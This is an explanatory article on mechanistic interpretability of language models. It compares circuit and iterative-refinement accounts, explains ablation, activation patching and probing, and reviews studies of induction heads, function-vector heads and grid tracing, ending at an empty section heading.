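# Circuits and iterative refinement in language models: whether specialised components and gradual computation can coexist

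## The two accounts and the methods used to test them

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and scores every possible next piece of text. Engineers design its architecture and training process, and training sets its weights, often billions of them. Nobody writes down the method the finished network uses to get from "The Colosseum is in" to "Rome". Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how to recover such methods from the network's internal values. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes much of this work as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, guess what each part does, and then check the guess.

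Some researchers explain language models in terms of circuits, which are small sets of connected, specialised parts. Induction heads, for example, copy the continuation of an earlier pattern. Other researchers describe iterative refinement, in which many layers each make a small correction to a running prediction. Whether the two accounts conflict depends on how strongly they are stated and on what a given experiment measures, and both are hard to judge without some knowledge of how the models work.

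### One prompt through the network

The Colosseum prompt comes from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a guide to one of the methods below. Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. It then keeps one vector at each token position, and every later part of the network adds to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

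If the network had no layers and converted the embedding of "in" directly into scores, those scores could reflect only which tokens tend to follow "in", because no information from "Colosseum" would have reached the last position. Any better prediction has to come from the layers, each of which has two stages.

The first stage is attention. An attention head gives a weight to each position up to the current one, takes the weighted sum of what it reads there, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. In the notation of Elhage and colleagues, with x(j) for the vector at position j and A(i,j) for the weight that position i gives to position j, the head adds

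W_O · Σ_j A(i,j) · W_V · x(j)

at position i. The weights A come from a separate pair of matrices, so where a head reads from is one question and what it carries over is another. On the Colosseum prompt, a head might attend from "in" back to "Colosseum" and bring over information about the landmark. A layer holds many heads, which run in parallel, and their outputs simply add up.

The second stage, the MLP, processes each position separately, so it cannot fetch information from elsewhere in the prompt. It can transform information already at that position, for instance by turning a representation of the Colosseum into one that favours "Rome". Real models may not divide the work this neatly. GPT-3 has 96 of these two-stage layers. After the last one, the model multiplies the final vector by an output matrix to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function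 then turns the logits into probabilities.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out the steps for the common design. With h(l) for the residual stream on entering layer l, a(l) for the summed output of the heads and m(l) for the output of the MLP layer:

a(l) = Attention(Norm(h(l)))

m(l) = MLP(Norm(h(l) + a(l)))

h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

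Norm is a rescaling step that keeps the numbers in a workable range. Shorter versions of the equations leave it out, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that those are schematic. Designs vary too. In the Pythia models, which researchers often study, the two stages run side by side and the MLP layer reads h(l) without a(l). In either design, substituting the last equation into itself, layer after layer, gives

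h(L) = h(0) + a(0) + m(0) + a(1) + m(1) + … + a(L−1) + m(L−1).

The final state is the embedding plus everything the layers added. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses this to justify splitting the model's output into parts. Extending the split to the logits requires a simplification, because the last Norm divides the whole vector by a number that depends on all of its contents. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) holds that number fixed for a given prompt. The logit of "Rome" is then, up to a constant, a sum with one term per component, and each term is called that component's direct effect.

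The terms in the sum depend on one another. In a two-layer network, where h(2) = h(0) + a(0) + m(0) + a(1) + m(1), deleting a(0) removes one term but also changes m(0), a(1) and m(1), because they were all computed from states that contained a(0). A head in the first layer could therefore have no direct effect on "Rome" and still be indispensable, because a later part uses what it wrote. Deleting a head with a large direct effect could also matter little, if changes in later parts offset its loss.

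The equation is therefore compatible with both accounts. A single head works in a small subspace of the residual stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues point out that two heads can write to separate subspaces and never interact. What a head adds stays there until something removes it, so a head ten layers later can read exactly that addition. Circuits need this kind of separate communication between heads. But forty layers can also each add a little along the direction that raises the logit of "Rome", and the residual stream then looks like a guess that steadily improves.

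### A strong and a weak form of each account

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) state the circuit account precisely in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They treat the model as a graph, with attention heads and MLP layers as nodes and their connections as edges, and define a circuit as a subgraph that runs from input to output. An ideal circuit performs the task as well as the whole model does, the rest of the model cannot do the task without it, and none of its edges can be removed without hurting performance. The strong circuit account adds that each component has a fixed role. It holds that a few such components are both necessary and sufficient for a given behaviour.

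Shi and colleagues then tested six published circuits against the ideal. The two artificial circuits, which were hard-coded into the network, met all three conditions. Of the four from trained transformers, the induction circuit met two conditions, a circuit for completing Python documentation met one, and the other two met none. All four were still far from random subgraphs, and this intermediate result is about what the weak circuit account predicts. On that account, some components have recognisable roles in some behaviours and matter much more than the average component, and a modest set of them reproduces most of the behaviour. Other parts may also contribute or be able to substitute for them. This is closer to what people who look for circuits usually claim. Heimersheim and Nanda write that such work typically does not claim to have found the smallest set of components, and they would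 be content with a circuit that restores, say, 90% of the model's performance.

For refinement, a common definition comes from work by Jastrzębski and colleagues on image classifiers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) extends it to transformers: each layer reliably moves the state in a direction that lowers the loss, the measure of prediction error that training minimises. For a small update u to a state h,

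loss(h + u) ≈ loss(h) + u · ∇loss(h),

so the update helps when it points against the gradient. As a definition this is fairly undemanding. One layer could make its improvement by looking up a fact and another by copying a name, and both would qualify. It can serve, loosened a little, as the weak refinement account: successive updates tend, on the whole, to bring the state closer to a good prediction.

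The strong refinement account adds that the layers are nearly interchangeable. They all make small adjustments to the same estimate, and neither the presence of a particular layer nor the order of the layers matters much. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* gives this some support. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models without retraining, and the models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. But removing or moving the first layer ruined the predictions, as did swapping the last two layers in Pythia, so interchangeability is at best a property of the middle layers. The measurements also cover a million tokens of general text, so a layer that is vital to one uncommon behaviour could still appear unimportant.

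The strong forms of the two accounts cannot both be true of the same behaviour in the same model. If a few components are necessary for a behaviour, deleting a layer that contains one of them should destroy the behaviour, and deleting any other layer should have no effect on it. If the layers are interchangeable, deleting any one of them should impair the behaviour slightly and by roughly the same amount.

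The weak forms are compatible, as an invented case shows. Suppose that at the end of the Colosseum prompt "Rome" leads "Paris" by 4 logits. A head in layer 9 that retrieves information about the landmark directly contributes 1.5 of these, the MLP layer in layer 12 contributes 1.0, a second head in layer 14 contributes 0.8, and a dozen other components contribute the remaining 0.7 in small amounts. Someone could correctly describe this as the work of specialised parts after examining the components, or as a lead that grows in stages after measuring it at each layer. Neither strong form is true here, because "Rome" would still lead by 2.5 without the direct contribution of the layer-9 head, and yet layer 9 is clearly not interchangeable with its neighbours.

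Researchers differ on how far the accounts conflict. *Is One Layer Enough?* (Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026), whose experiments concern models for tabular data, calls the two hypotheses "non-competing". Csordás and colleagues see a tension because they find it odd that a network relying on mechanisms that span several layers would tolerate the loss of whole layers. Rushing and Nanda contrast refinement with "complex circuits" as general pictures of what layers do, but accept that some tasks may be too basic, or too resource-intensive, for several heads to share in the way refinement suggests. Much of this disagreement comes from treating different questions as one.

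### Four questions in place of one

A part is specialised if it has one job. An experiment on a single task can show only what a head does in that task. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that individual neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things, so the head that fetches landmarks may do something quite different when the model processes computer code.

A behaviour is localised if a few parts of the model suffice for it. Localisation is easily confused with specialisation, but either can hold without the other. Forty attention heads could all be specialised for copying names, and the behaviour would then be spread across forty heads. Or three heads could suffice for a task while each does ten other things on other text.

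The question of composition is whether later components depend on the results of earlier ones. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a made-up circuit with this kind of dependence, which completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the second layer then responds to the mixture of the two words and raises the logit of "Prize", which it could not do without the head. In a real model, researchers can look for such links in the weights. Multiplying the matrix through which one component writes by the matrix through which a later one reads gives what Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights, which measure how far the later component picks up what the earlier one wrote.

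A computation is gradual if the prediction readable from the residual stream improves step by step. The Nobel circuit is not gradual, because nothing favours "Prize" after the first layer and the answer appears after the second. Conversely, a prediction can improve gradually without any composition, for example when ten heads each add 0.4 to the correct logit regardless of what the others do.

Whether the computation looks gradual also depends on the scale used to measure it. Components add to logits, and probability grows exponentially with the logit over much of its range, so an extra 2 on one logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value. Heimersheim and Nanda show this in a patching experiment on GPT-2 medium with a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. Around layer 17, a modest rise in the logit difference, the gap between the right answer's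 logit and a wrong one's, corresponds to a jump in probability. Where measures disagree, they trust the logit difference most. Claims that an answer appears "suddenly" should therefore be checked against the units used.

The strong accounts lead to opposed answers on most of these questions, which is why the debate can look like a single dispute.

| Question | Strong circuits | Strong refinement |
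|---|---|---|
| Specialisation: does a part have one job? | Yes, a fixed one | No, layers do much the same thing |
| Localisation: do few parts suffice? | Yes, and the behaviour fails without them | No, the whole depth shares the work |
| Composition: do later parts need earlier results? | Usually, along particular connections | They need only the running estimate, whichever layers supplied it |
| Gradualness: does the readable prediction improve step by step? | It may, or the answer may arrive all at once | Yes, a little at nearly every layer |

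For a real model the answer to all four may be yes, and it may change from one behaviour to the next.

### Ablation

Researchers ablate a component by replacing its output during a run with something uninformative and seeing how the prediction changes. Ablation methods differ in what replaces the output.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with the zero vector. On the Colosseum prompt, one would zero the output of the layer-9 head and record how far the logit of "Rome" falls. Zero is the simplest replacement but a somewhat arbitrary one, since it has no special meaning inside the network and may never occur in normal use.

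Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of prompts, such as a thousand sentences of the form "The [landmark] is in". As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, this deletes what varies across the set and keeps what is constant. The choice of prompts therefore determines what the experiment tests. With these prompts, ablating a head would remove its information about which landmark is named but keep anything it contributes to the general expectation of a place name.

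Resample ablation replaces a component's output with the output it had on another prompt, such as a random sentence from the training data, and repeats this with many prompts. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) stresses how much this differs from mean ablation, which inserts the average activation, whereas resampling averages the effects of different activations. Suppose a head writes +2 along some direction on half of all prompts and −2 on the other half, and a later neuron fires only when this value is above +1. Mean ablation inserts the average, 0, so the neuron never fires, while under resampling it fires half the time.

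All three measure the full effect of losing a component, including its effect through later parts of the model, so they help test whether the component is necessary. If the logit falls by less than the component's direct effect, later parts have compensated for some of the loss, which is called self-repair.

Experimenters can also ablate single connections. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) does this in a two-layer transformer, replacing what passes along one connection at a time with its batch average and tracing circuits from the resulting changes in the prediction. To test localisation, experimenters can instead ablate everything outside a proposed circuit and run the circuit on its own. The circuit's faithfulness is how closely the result matches the full model's. One of Shi and colleagues' measures of faithfulness is the average of |s(M) − s(C)|,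 where s(M) is the model's score on a prompt and s(C) is the circuit's. A smaller average means a more faithful circuit.

### Activation patching

Patching also overwrites internal values, but with values from a run on a second prompt, chosen to differ in one respect. For example, the experimenter runs "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs "The Colosseum is in" with one saved activation inserted and checks whether the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". The prompts share their grammar and both call for a place name, so the comparison excludes components that handle only those things and isolates the ones that carry the landmark's identity. A different pair of prompts would isolate something else. In another example from Heimersheim and Nanda, one prompt is about the Colosseum's city and the other is about its country, so patching between them identifies the parts that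 determine which fact about the building the model recalls.

The procedure runs in two directions between the Colosseum prompt, called clean, and the Louvre prompt, called corrupted. Noising copies the layer-9 head's output from the corrupted run into the clean run and checks whether "Rome" drops out, which tests whether the head's normal output is necessary to maintain the answer. Denoising copies the head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run and checks whether "Rome" appears, which tests whether that output is sufficient to restore the answer.

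Heimersheim and Nanda argue that noising and denoising are not mirror images, and they illustrate this with logic gates. In an AND gate, component C produces the answer only if A and B both supply their part. Noising either A or B breaks the answer, but denoising A alone does not restore it because B is still corrupted. In an OR gate, C needs only one of the two. Noising A alone has no effect because B still supplies what C needs, while denoising either one restores the answer. The AND gate resembles a chain in which a later head depends on an earlier one, and the OR gate resembles a pair of redundant heads. An experimenter who only noises or only denoises can therefore miss parts of one arrangement or the other.

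Sufficiency also has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. In the Nobel circuit, denoising the second-layer neuron alone restores "Prize", because the saved value already reflects the earlier head's output. Successful denoising shows that the patched values form a complete cross-section of the computation at some depth, but not how many steps produced them. Path patching partly addresses this by letting the inserted value reach only one chosen later component, so it directly tests composition.

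### Probing

Ablation and patching change a run. Probing only reads from it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the basic idea: train a classifier to predict some property from a model's representations. For the linear kind, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) writes

ŷ = g(W · h(l) + b),

where h(l) is the activation at layer l, ŷ is the predicted property, g turns the result into a prediction, and W and b are what the probe learns from labelled examples. One might collect the layer-10 state at the last token of a thousand landmark names, label each by country, and see whether the probe can tell Italian landmarks from French ones that it has not seen before.

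High accuracy means that the property can be decoded from that layer in that form. Probing every layer shows where the property becomes decodable and whether it does so gradually. Lens methods also provide evidence about gradualness, but they read out a next-token prediction instead of a chosen property. Low probe accuracy is harder to interpret, since the property may be absent or the probe may be too simple to find it. A probe can also succeed on information that has no influence on the output. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend probes only as a source of hypotheses. If a probe can decode the country from the layer-10 state, the next experiment is to alter that part of the state and see whether the output "Rome" changes.

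## Induction heads and in-context learning

A language model usually predicts the end of a text better than its beginning, because names and phrases from the beginning come up again. Researchers call this in-context learning, since the improvement comes from the prompt while the weights stay fixed. The simplest method is copying. If B followed A once, B is a reasonable guess the next time A appears, whatever A and B are. Elhage and colleagues traced this copying to the weights of a small transformer and found a circuit of two attention heads in different layers. Researchers have since disagreed about how much of in-context learning that circuit explains.

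### How two heads complete a pattern

Suppose a text contains A, then B, and later A again. To predict B, a head at the second A has to read from B's position. But the embedding of B contains nothing about the token before it, so a first-layer head cannot pick out the token that followed A.

Two attention heads can together continue the sequence A B … A with B. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before and copies that token's identity forward, which adds "preceded by A" to the residual stream at B's position. In a later layer, the induction head at the second A matches on "preceded by A", reads from B's position, and raises the logit of B.

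The pair of matrices that sets a head's attention weights forms its query-key part. For a head at position i that might read from position j, the score is

s(i,j) = (W_Q · x(i)) · (W_K · x(j)),

where the first bracket is the query and the second is the key. A softmax over all positions up to i turns the scores into attention weights. The other pair, W_O and W_V, forms the output-value part.

The invented text A B C A, which has three distinct tokens, illustrates the arithmetic. Each position has a vector of six numbers. The first three identify the current token, and the last three are free for other uses.

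| Position | Token | Embedding | After the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (1, 0, 0; 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0; 0, 0, 0) |
| 2 | B | (0, 1, 0; 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0; 1, 0, 0) |
| 3 | C | (0, 0, 1; 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1; 0, 1, 0) |
| 4 | A | (1, 0, 0; 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0; 0, 0, 1) |

The induction head at position 4 takes its query from the first three numbers, (1, 0, 0), and its keys from the last three numbers at every position. Only the key at position 2 matches. If the head's weights multiply a match by 5, the scores are 0, 5, 0 and 0, and the softmax gives position 2 a weight of 0.98. If the output-value part copies the first three numbers it reads and multiplies them by 4, the head adds about 3.9 to the logit of B and less than 0.1 to the others.

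Without the previous-token head, all four keys are zero and the induction head spreads its attention evenly. It then adds 2 to the logit of A and 1 each to B and C, which favours the wrong token. If the output matrix gives zero weight to the last three numbers, the previous-token head affects the logits only through the induction head.

Elhage and colleagues found this arrangement in a two-layer transformer without MLP layers. To see which heads fed which, they computed the virtual weights between each first-layer head and the query-key part of each second-layer head, scaled by the sizes of the matrices involved. Significant composition ran through the keys, from a single first-layer head to a few second-layer heads. Most heads took little part in it. (They later corrected an error in their diagram of these measurements, which came from a software bug.)

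Elhage and colleagues then tested the heads on random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. The second-layer heads still attended to the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence. The weights also fit this account. A matrix that maps tokens to themselves tends to have positive eigenvalues, and the induction heads' matrices for both matching and copying had strongly positive ones. The researchers had picked these heads partly for the strength of their composition, but that strength does not determine the sign of the eigenvalues, so the check was not circular. They warn that positive eigenvalues are evidence of copying but do not prove it.

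*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports signs that a second mechanism in GPT-2 can produce the same behaviour. An earlier head finds the previous A and copies its position, and the induction head shifts that position forward by one and reads from there. A head can therefore behave like an induction head without being part of the circuit in the example.

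### The case from training and ablation

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models too. They studied 34 transformers, from one-layer models to one with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. Because they could not identify the mechanism from the weights of models with MLP layers, they defined induction heads by behaviour. On repeated random tokens, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raise that token's probability.

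They measured in-context learning as the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th. This gap widened abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, from below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) to about 0.4. With a gap of 0.4 nats, the model gives the right token about one and a half times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, taking a geometric average. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the training loss showed a visible bump. One-layer models, which cannot compose heads, showed none of these changes.

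This abruptness concerns training time, and leaves open whether the computation in a trained model is gradual across its layers.

Two things that appear together may share a cause, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. They let each head blend the key at position j with the key before it:

k′(j) = σ(α) · k(j) + (1 − σ(α)) · k(j−1),

where α is a number the head learns and σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. With this change a head can match on the preceding token without help from another head. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than before.

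The ablations gave the most direct evidence. In small models without MLP layers, removing induction heads eliminated almost all of the measured in-context learning, while removing most other heads appeared to increase it. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge or by copying, so copying contributes more when general knowledge is damaged. The in-context learning score is a difference between two losses, so it can rise while the model gets worse.

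They had no ablations for the full-scale models, and they graded their own evidence accordingly.

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

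The full-scale models had only 14 or 15 saved snapshots each, compared with 200 for the small ones, so the shape of their training curves is less certain. Olsson and colleagues also suggest a rival explanation, that other kinds of composing heads may form in the same window and, above some model size, could together matter more than induction heads.

### Function-vector heads and few-shot tasks

In-context learning also commonly means learning from a few-shot prompt, in which the user gives several worked examples, such as words paired with their opposites, and the model has to apply the same rule to a new word. Copying what followed an earlier token does not obviously help here, because the new word has not appeared before.

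*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) proposes a different mechanism for such tasks. Certain heads write a compact vector that represents the task, and adding this vector to activations in another run can make the model perform the task without useful examples. The paper reports that in GPT-J, the heads with the largest effects attend mostly to the answers in the examples, much as induction heads would. Only some of these heads behave like induction heads on repeated random tokens.

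Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored each head for induction by its attention on a random sequence repeated once. To score it as a function-vector head, they shuffled the answers in a few-shot prompt, so that the examples no longer showed the rule. They then replaced the head's output with its average over intact prompts for the same task. The score is

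f(shuffled prompt, head's output replaced)[y] − f(shuffled prompt)[y],

where f(…)[y] is the model's output for the correct answer y. A head scores highly if its average output restores information about the task that the shuffled examples no longer supply.

The induction heads and function-vector heads were mostly separate. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. But the scores were related. In most models, a typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. This could mislead an ablation study, because if removing a hundred induction heads lowers few-shot accuracy, the loss may come from a few that also carry task information.

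Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran their mean ablations twice, the second time leaving in place any head that also ranked in the top 2% of the other kind. In the first run, removing induction heads did more harm than removing random heads. In the second, it did about as little harm as random removal in models above a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially. The two kinds had similar effects in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters, and the gap between them grew with model size. The heads' scores showed no matching trend, so it is unclear why function-vector heads matter more in larger models.

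The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt chose them for their effect on few-shot answers, but chose induction heads for where they attend on random text, so we would expect function-vector heads to matter more for few-shot accuracy. The study did use separate tasks to select and test the heads, which rules out the simplest form of circularity. Removing pure induction heads did little harm, and that result does not depend on how the function-vector heads were chosen.

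Much of the conflict between Yin and Steinhardt's results and those of Olsson and colleagues comes from what each group measured. When Yin and Steinhardt used the difference between loss early and late in the context, the two kinds of heads switched order of importance. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads harmed this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, though the gap shrank as models grew. So induction heads can be important for using repetition in ordinary text and nearly dispensable for inferring a rule from ten examples.

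Heads also change roles during training. Yin and Steinhardt followed seven Pythia models through eight checkpoints each. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads had first scored highly for induction, and their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head moved in the other direction. They suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps the model learn the more effective one, but they did not test this by suppressing induction heads during training. Minegishi et al., in *Beyond Induction Heads*, studied a smaller setting where a model must infer a task from examples. They also found several phases of learning, each with its own circuit, whereas simple copying produces only one phase.

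### Induction inside a larger circuit

In text classification, the prompt gives a few labelled sentences and then an unlabelled one. The model may be able to label it using something like induction if it can match whole sentences by meaning instead of matching identical tokens. *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (Cho, Kato and colleagues, 2025) proposed a circuit of this kind, based on experiments with Llama 3 and Falcon models and six classification datasets.

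Their circuit has three steps. The model first gathers the meaning of each sentence at the token just before its label, such as the colon in "Label:". Heads then copy that meaning onto the label, as a previous-token head would. Finally, induction heads at the end of the prompt attend to labels whose copied meaning resembles that of the new sentence, and copy those labels into the prediction.

Cho and colleagues counted a head as an induction head if, from the end of the prompt, it gave the example labels more than five times the attention that an even spread would give them. More than half of these heads failed a similar threshold for attention to correct labels only, so they read from labels without reliably picking the right ones. Averaged over all heads, the preference for correct labels was weak. Cho and colleagues infer that only certain heads work in a subspace where sentences of the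 same class look similar. The heads that do select correct labels only partly overlap between datasets.

To test the circuit, they blocked attention between particular positions in Llama 3 8B. With four examples, the intact model classified 68.55% of the sentences correctly. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after blocking each route in every layer and after blocking an equal number of random connections.

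| Blocked route | Change | Random control |
|---|---|---|
| Example sentence to the token before its label | −30.60 | −1.61 |
| New sentence to the token before the answer | −28.38 | −0.55 |
| Token before an example's label to the label | −3.42 | −0.18 |
| Example labels to the token before the answer | −10.22 | −0.06 |

The last row shows the result of blocking the induction step. The model still scored 58.33%, compared with 50.65% when it had no examples, so some of the benefit of examples doesn't depend on this step. The figure in the third row is also smaller than a simple chain would suggest. Without the meaning of their sentences attached, the labels should be useless for matching, but the model could still use them to identify the possible answers, which may account for much of the ten points.

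Cho and colleagues suggest several other routes. Copies of the three-step circuit can run in parallel, with different heads in one layer working on different steps. Information can also reach the end of the prompt from the tokens before earlier labels, where the model has already made its own predictions. Blocking those connections in every layer lowered performance by 1.56 points, against 0.71 for the random control, so this shortcut probably contributes little. The meaning of the new sentence may also pass straight to the output without retrieval. The model's internal state contains enough information for this. In Llama 3 70B, a simple classifier that compares the state at layer 34 of 80 with the average state for each class reached 84.27%, while the full model's output reached 66.19%. As with any probe, the result does not show how much of that information the model uses.

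The ablations also block routes between positions for every head that uses them. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that they have not reduced the circuit to a minimal set of heads. Their results are stronger evidence for the order of the steps than for any claim about how few components carry them out.

### The grid-tracing dispute

Researchers have proposed two explanations for how Llama-3.1-8B performs the grid tracing task, one based on reorganised representations and the other on induction circuits. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They gave the model a long random walk in which each word is a horizontal or vertical neighbour of the one before, without describing the grid. They measured accuracy as the total probability the model gives to valid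 neighbours of the current word.

They also averaged the residual stream vectors for each word and used principal component analysis to plot the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. With enough context, the plot at layer 26 of 32 looked like the grid. In a version with the words on a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but on opposite sides by layer 26, matching their positions on the ring.

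To put a number on the change, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy,

E = Σ N(i,j) · ‖h(i) − h(j)‖²,

where h(i) is the average vector for word i and N(i,j) is 1 for neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy falls as neighbours move closer together. (It would also fall to zero if all 16 vectors became identical, but the plots show that they stay distinct.) The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model first reorganises its representations to match the grid and that this allows it to predict valid steps. They call the reorganisation sudden as context grows, although their own curves show the representation developing continuously over the walk. They also connect the falling energy with theories on which in-context learning is a form of implicit optimisation. On this reading, the model improves an estimate of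 the whole grid and then uses it, which is closer to refinement than to copying.

Copying was an obvious alternative, and Park and colleagues tested a version of it. If a model could name a word's neighbours perfectly after seeing the word once, its expected accuracy after l tokens on a grid of n words would be about

1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l.

For a grid of 25 words, the formula gives 0.87 after 50 tokens, and the model's accuracy did not follow such a curve. But the formula assumes perfect recall after a single exposure. An induction circuit whose output strengthens as matches accumulate would learn more slowly than the formula predicts, so the test does not rule one out.

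Arditi (2026) argues in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* that such a circuit is sufficient for the task. If "bird" has followed "apple" in the walk, then "bird" is a neighbour of "apple", so a model that repeats earlier pairs will always take valid steps. Arditi ranked all 1,024 heads of the same model by their attention on repeated random tokens, then set the outputs of the top heads to zero.

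| Heads removed | Approximate accuracy late in the walk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 |

Removing induction heads more than halved accuracy but left the grid visible in the plot. The grid alone is therefore not enough to produce good predictions. Removing previous-token heads disrupted the grid and also stopped accuracy from improving with more context.

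Arditi's explanation for the grid is that previous-token heads mix each word's vector with that of the word before it, which in a random walk is always a neighbour. To test this, he gave each word a random vector e(i) and mixed it once with the average of its neighbours' vectors:

e′(i) = e(i) + average of e(j) over the neighbours j of i.

The grid appeared in the plot. The arithmetic can be checked with a corner word, which has two neighbours, and an adjacent edge word, which has three. If the original vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, their dot product is 0. After mixing, the corner's vector contains half of the edge word's, and the edge word's contains a third of the corner's, so the dot product is 1/2 + 1/3, or 5/6. For words in opposite corners it is still 0. Individual activations in Llama also fitted the idea, since those for "math" after "plane" tended to lie between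 the averages for the two words.

Arditi acknowledges gaps in this account. A real head transforms what it copies, while the toy model adds the neighbour's vector unchanged. And previous-token heads work from the start of the walk, so simple mixing should produce the grid earlier than it does.

The ablations also leave open whether the grid arrangement itself contributes to accuracy, since previous-token heads could improve accuracy partly by creating it. Park and colleagues report a preliminary test in which changing activations along the plotted directions affected the model's predictions. *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, a replication on jackransome's personal blog, reports that removing a three-dimensional subspace containing most of the grid arrangement reduced accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing a random three-dimensional subspace had no effect.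 Removing both the subspace and the top previous-token heads reduced accuracy more than removing the heads alone.

This makes it hard to call the arrangement a pure byproduct, but it does not show that the model uses a map of the grid. The subspace is built from the average vectors of the 16 words, so removing it also removes some information about which word is current and which came before, both of which an induction circuit needs. Random directions are a weak control because three out of 4,096 would normally carry very little of what distinguishes the words. A better test would change a word's implied grid position while preserving its identity and that of its predecessor.

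Lepori and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, found that representations like the grid form as context grows, but that models often cannot use them flexibly for other tasks. This fits Arditi's view better than the idea of a general-purpose map, though a representation that is useless for other tasks could still help with this one. On present evidence, induction circuits explain most of the model's success at tracing the grid, and the causal role of the arrangement is unsettled.

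### Specialisation and localisation

Induction heads are specialised in a looser sense than their definition suggests. Olsson and colleagues looked for heads in their 13-billion-parameter model that passed the test on random tokens and also did something more abstract. One attended from a sentence in one language to the matching place in an earlier translation. Another, given lines that each followed one of several templates, put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. Olsson and colleagues suggest that such heads find something similar earlier in the text and continue by analogy, with literal copying as the special case where the match is exact. Such a head has one job if it is described by this operation, but at least two if it is described by the content it handles.

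The heads that change roles during training raise the same problem. Yin and Steinhardt consider that these heads may keep performing induction but combine it with other functions, which would lower their induction scores. They think this is less likely, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still considerably harms performance. But those heads do not combine the two functions, so the result provides little evidence about heads that might. It is safest to use "induction head" to describe what a head does on a given kind of text at a given point in training.

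Some behaviours are more localised than others. In small attention-only models, a few heads account for nearly all of the measured in-context learning. In grid tracing, the top 32 induction heads make up 3% of the model's heads. Removing them lowers accuracy by about 50 percentage points, whereas removing 32 random heads lowers it by about 5. The remaining accuracy of 0.40 is roughly twice what guessing among the 16 words would give, so other heads must also contribute to the task or partly compensate when the induction heads are removed.

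These ablations test whether heads are necessary, but Yin and Steinhardt also ran an experiment closer to a test of sufficiency. They summed the average outputs of the top 2% of function-vector heads for a task, then added the result to the residual stream a third of the way through the model as it processed prompts with shuffled answers. In most models, though not Pythia 2.8B, this recovered most of the accuracy of intact prompts. About 20 heads can thus be enough to specify the task in a model with 1,024. The experiment does not show how many components in the remaining layers are needed to perform it.

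## Reading the prediction layer by layer

Ablation can show which heads a behaviour depends on, but not whether the prediction forms gradually. To study that, researchers turn the residual stream after each layer into a next-token prediction and track how it changes from layer to layer. The resulting curves are usually smooth, and researchers often cite them in support of iterative refinement, an idea that came from work on image classifiers and is slightly older than the transformer.

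### Refinement in image networks

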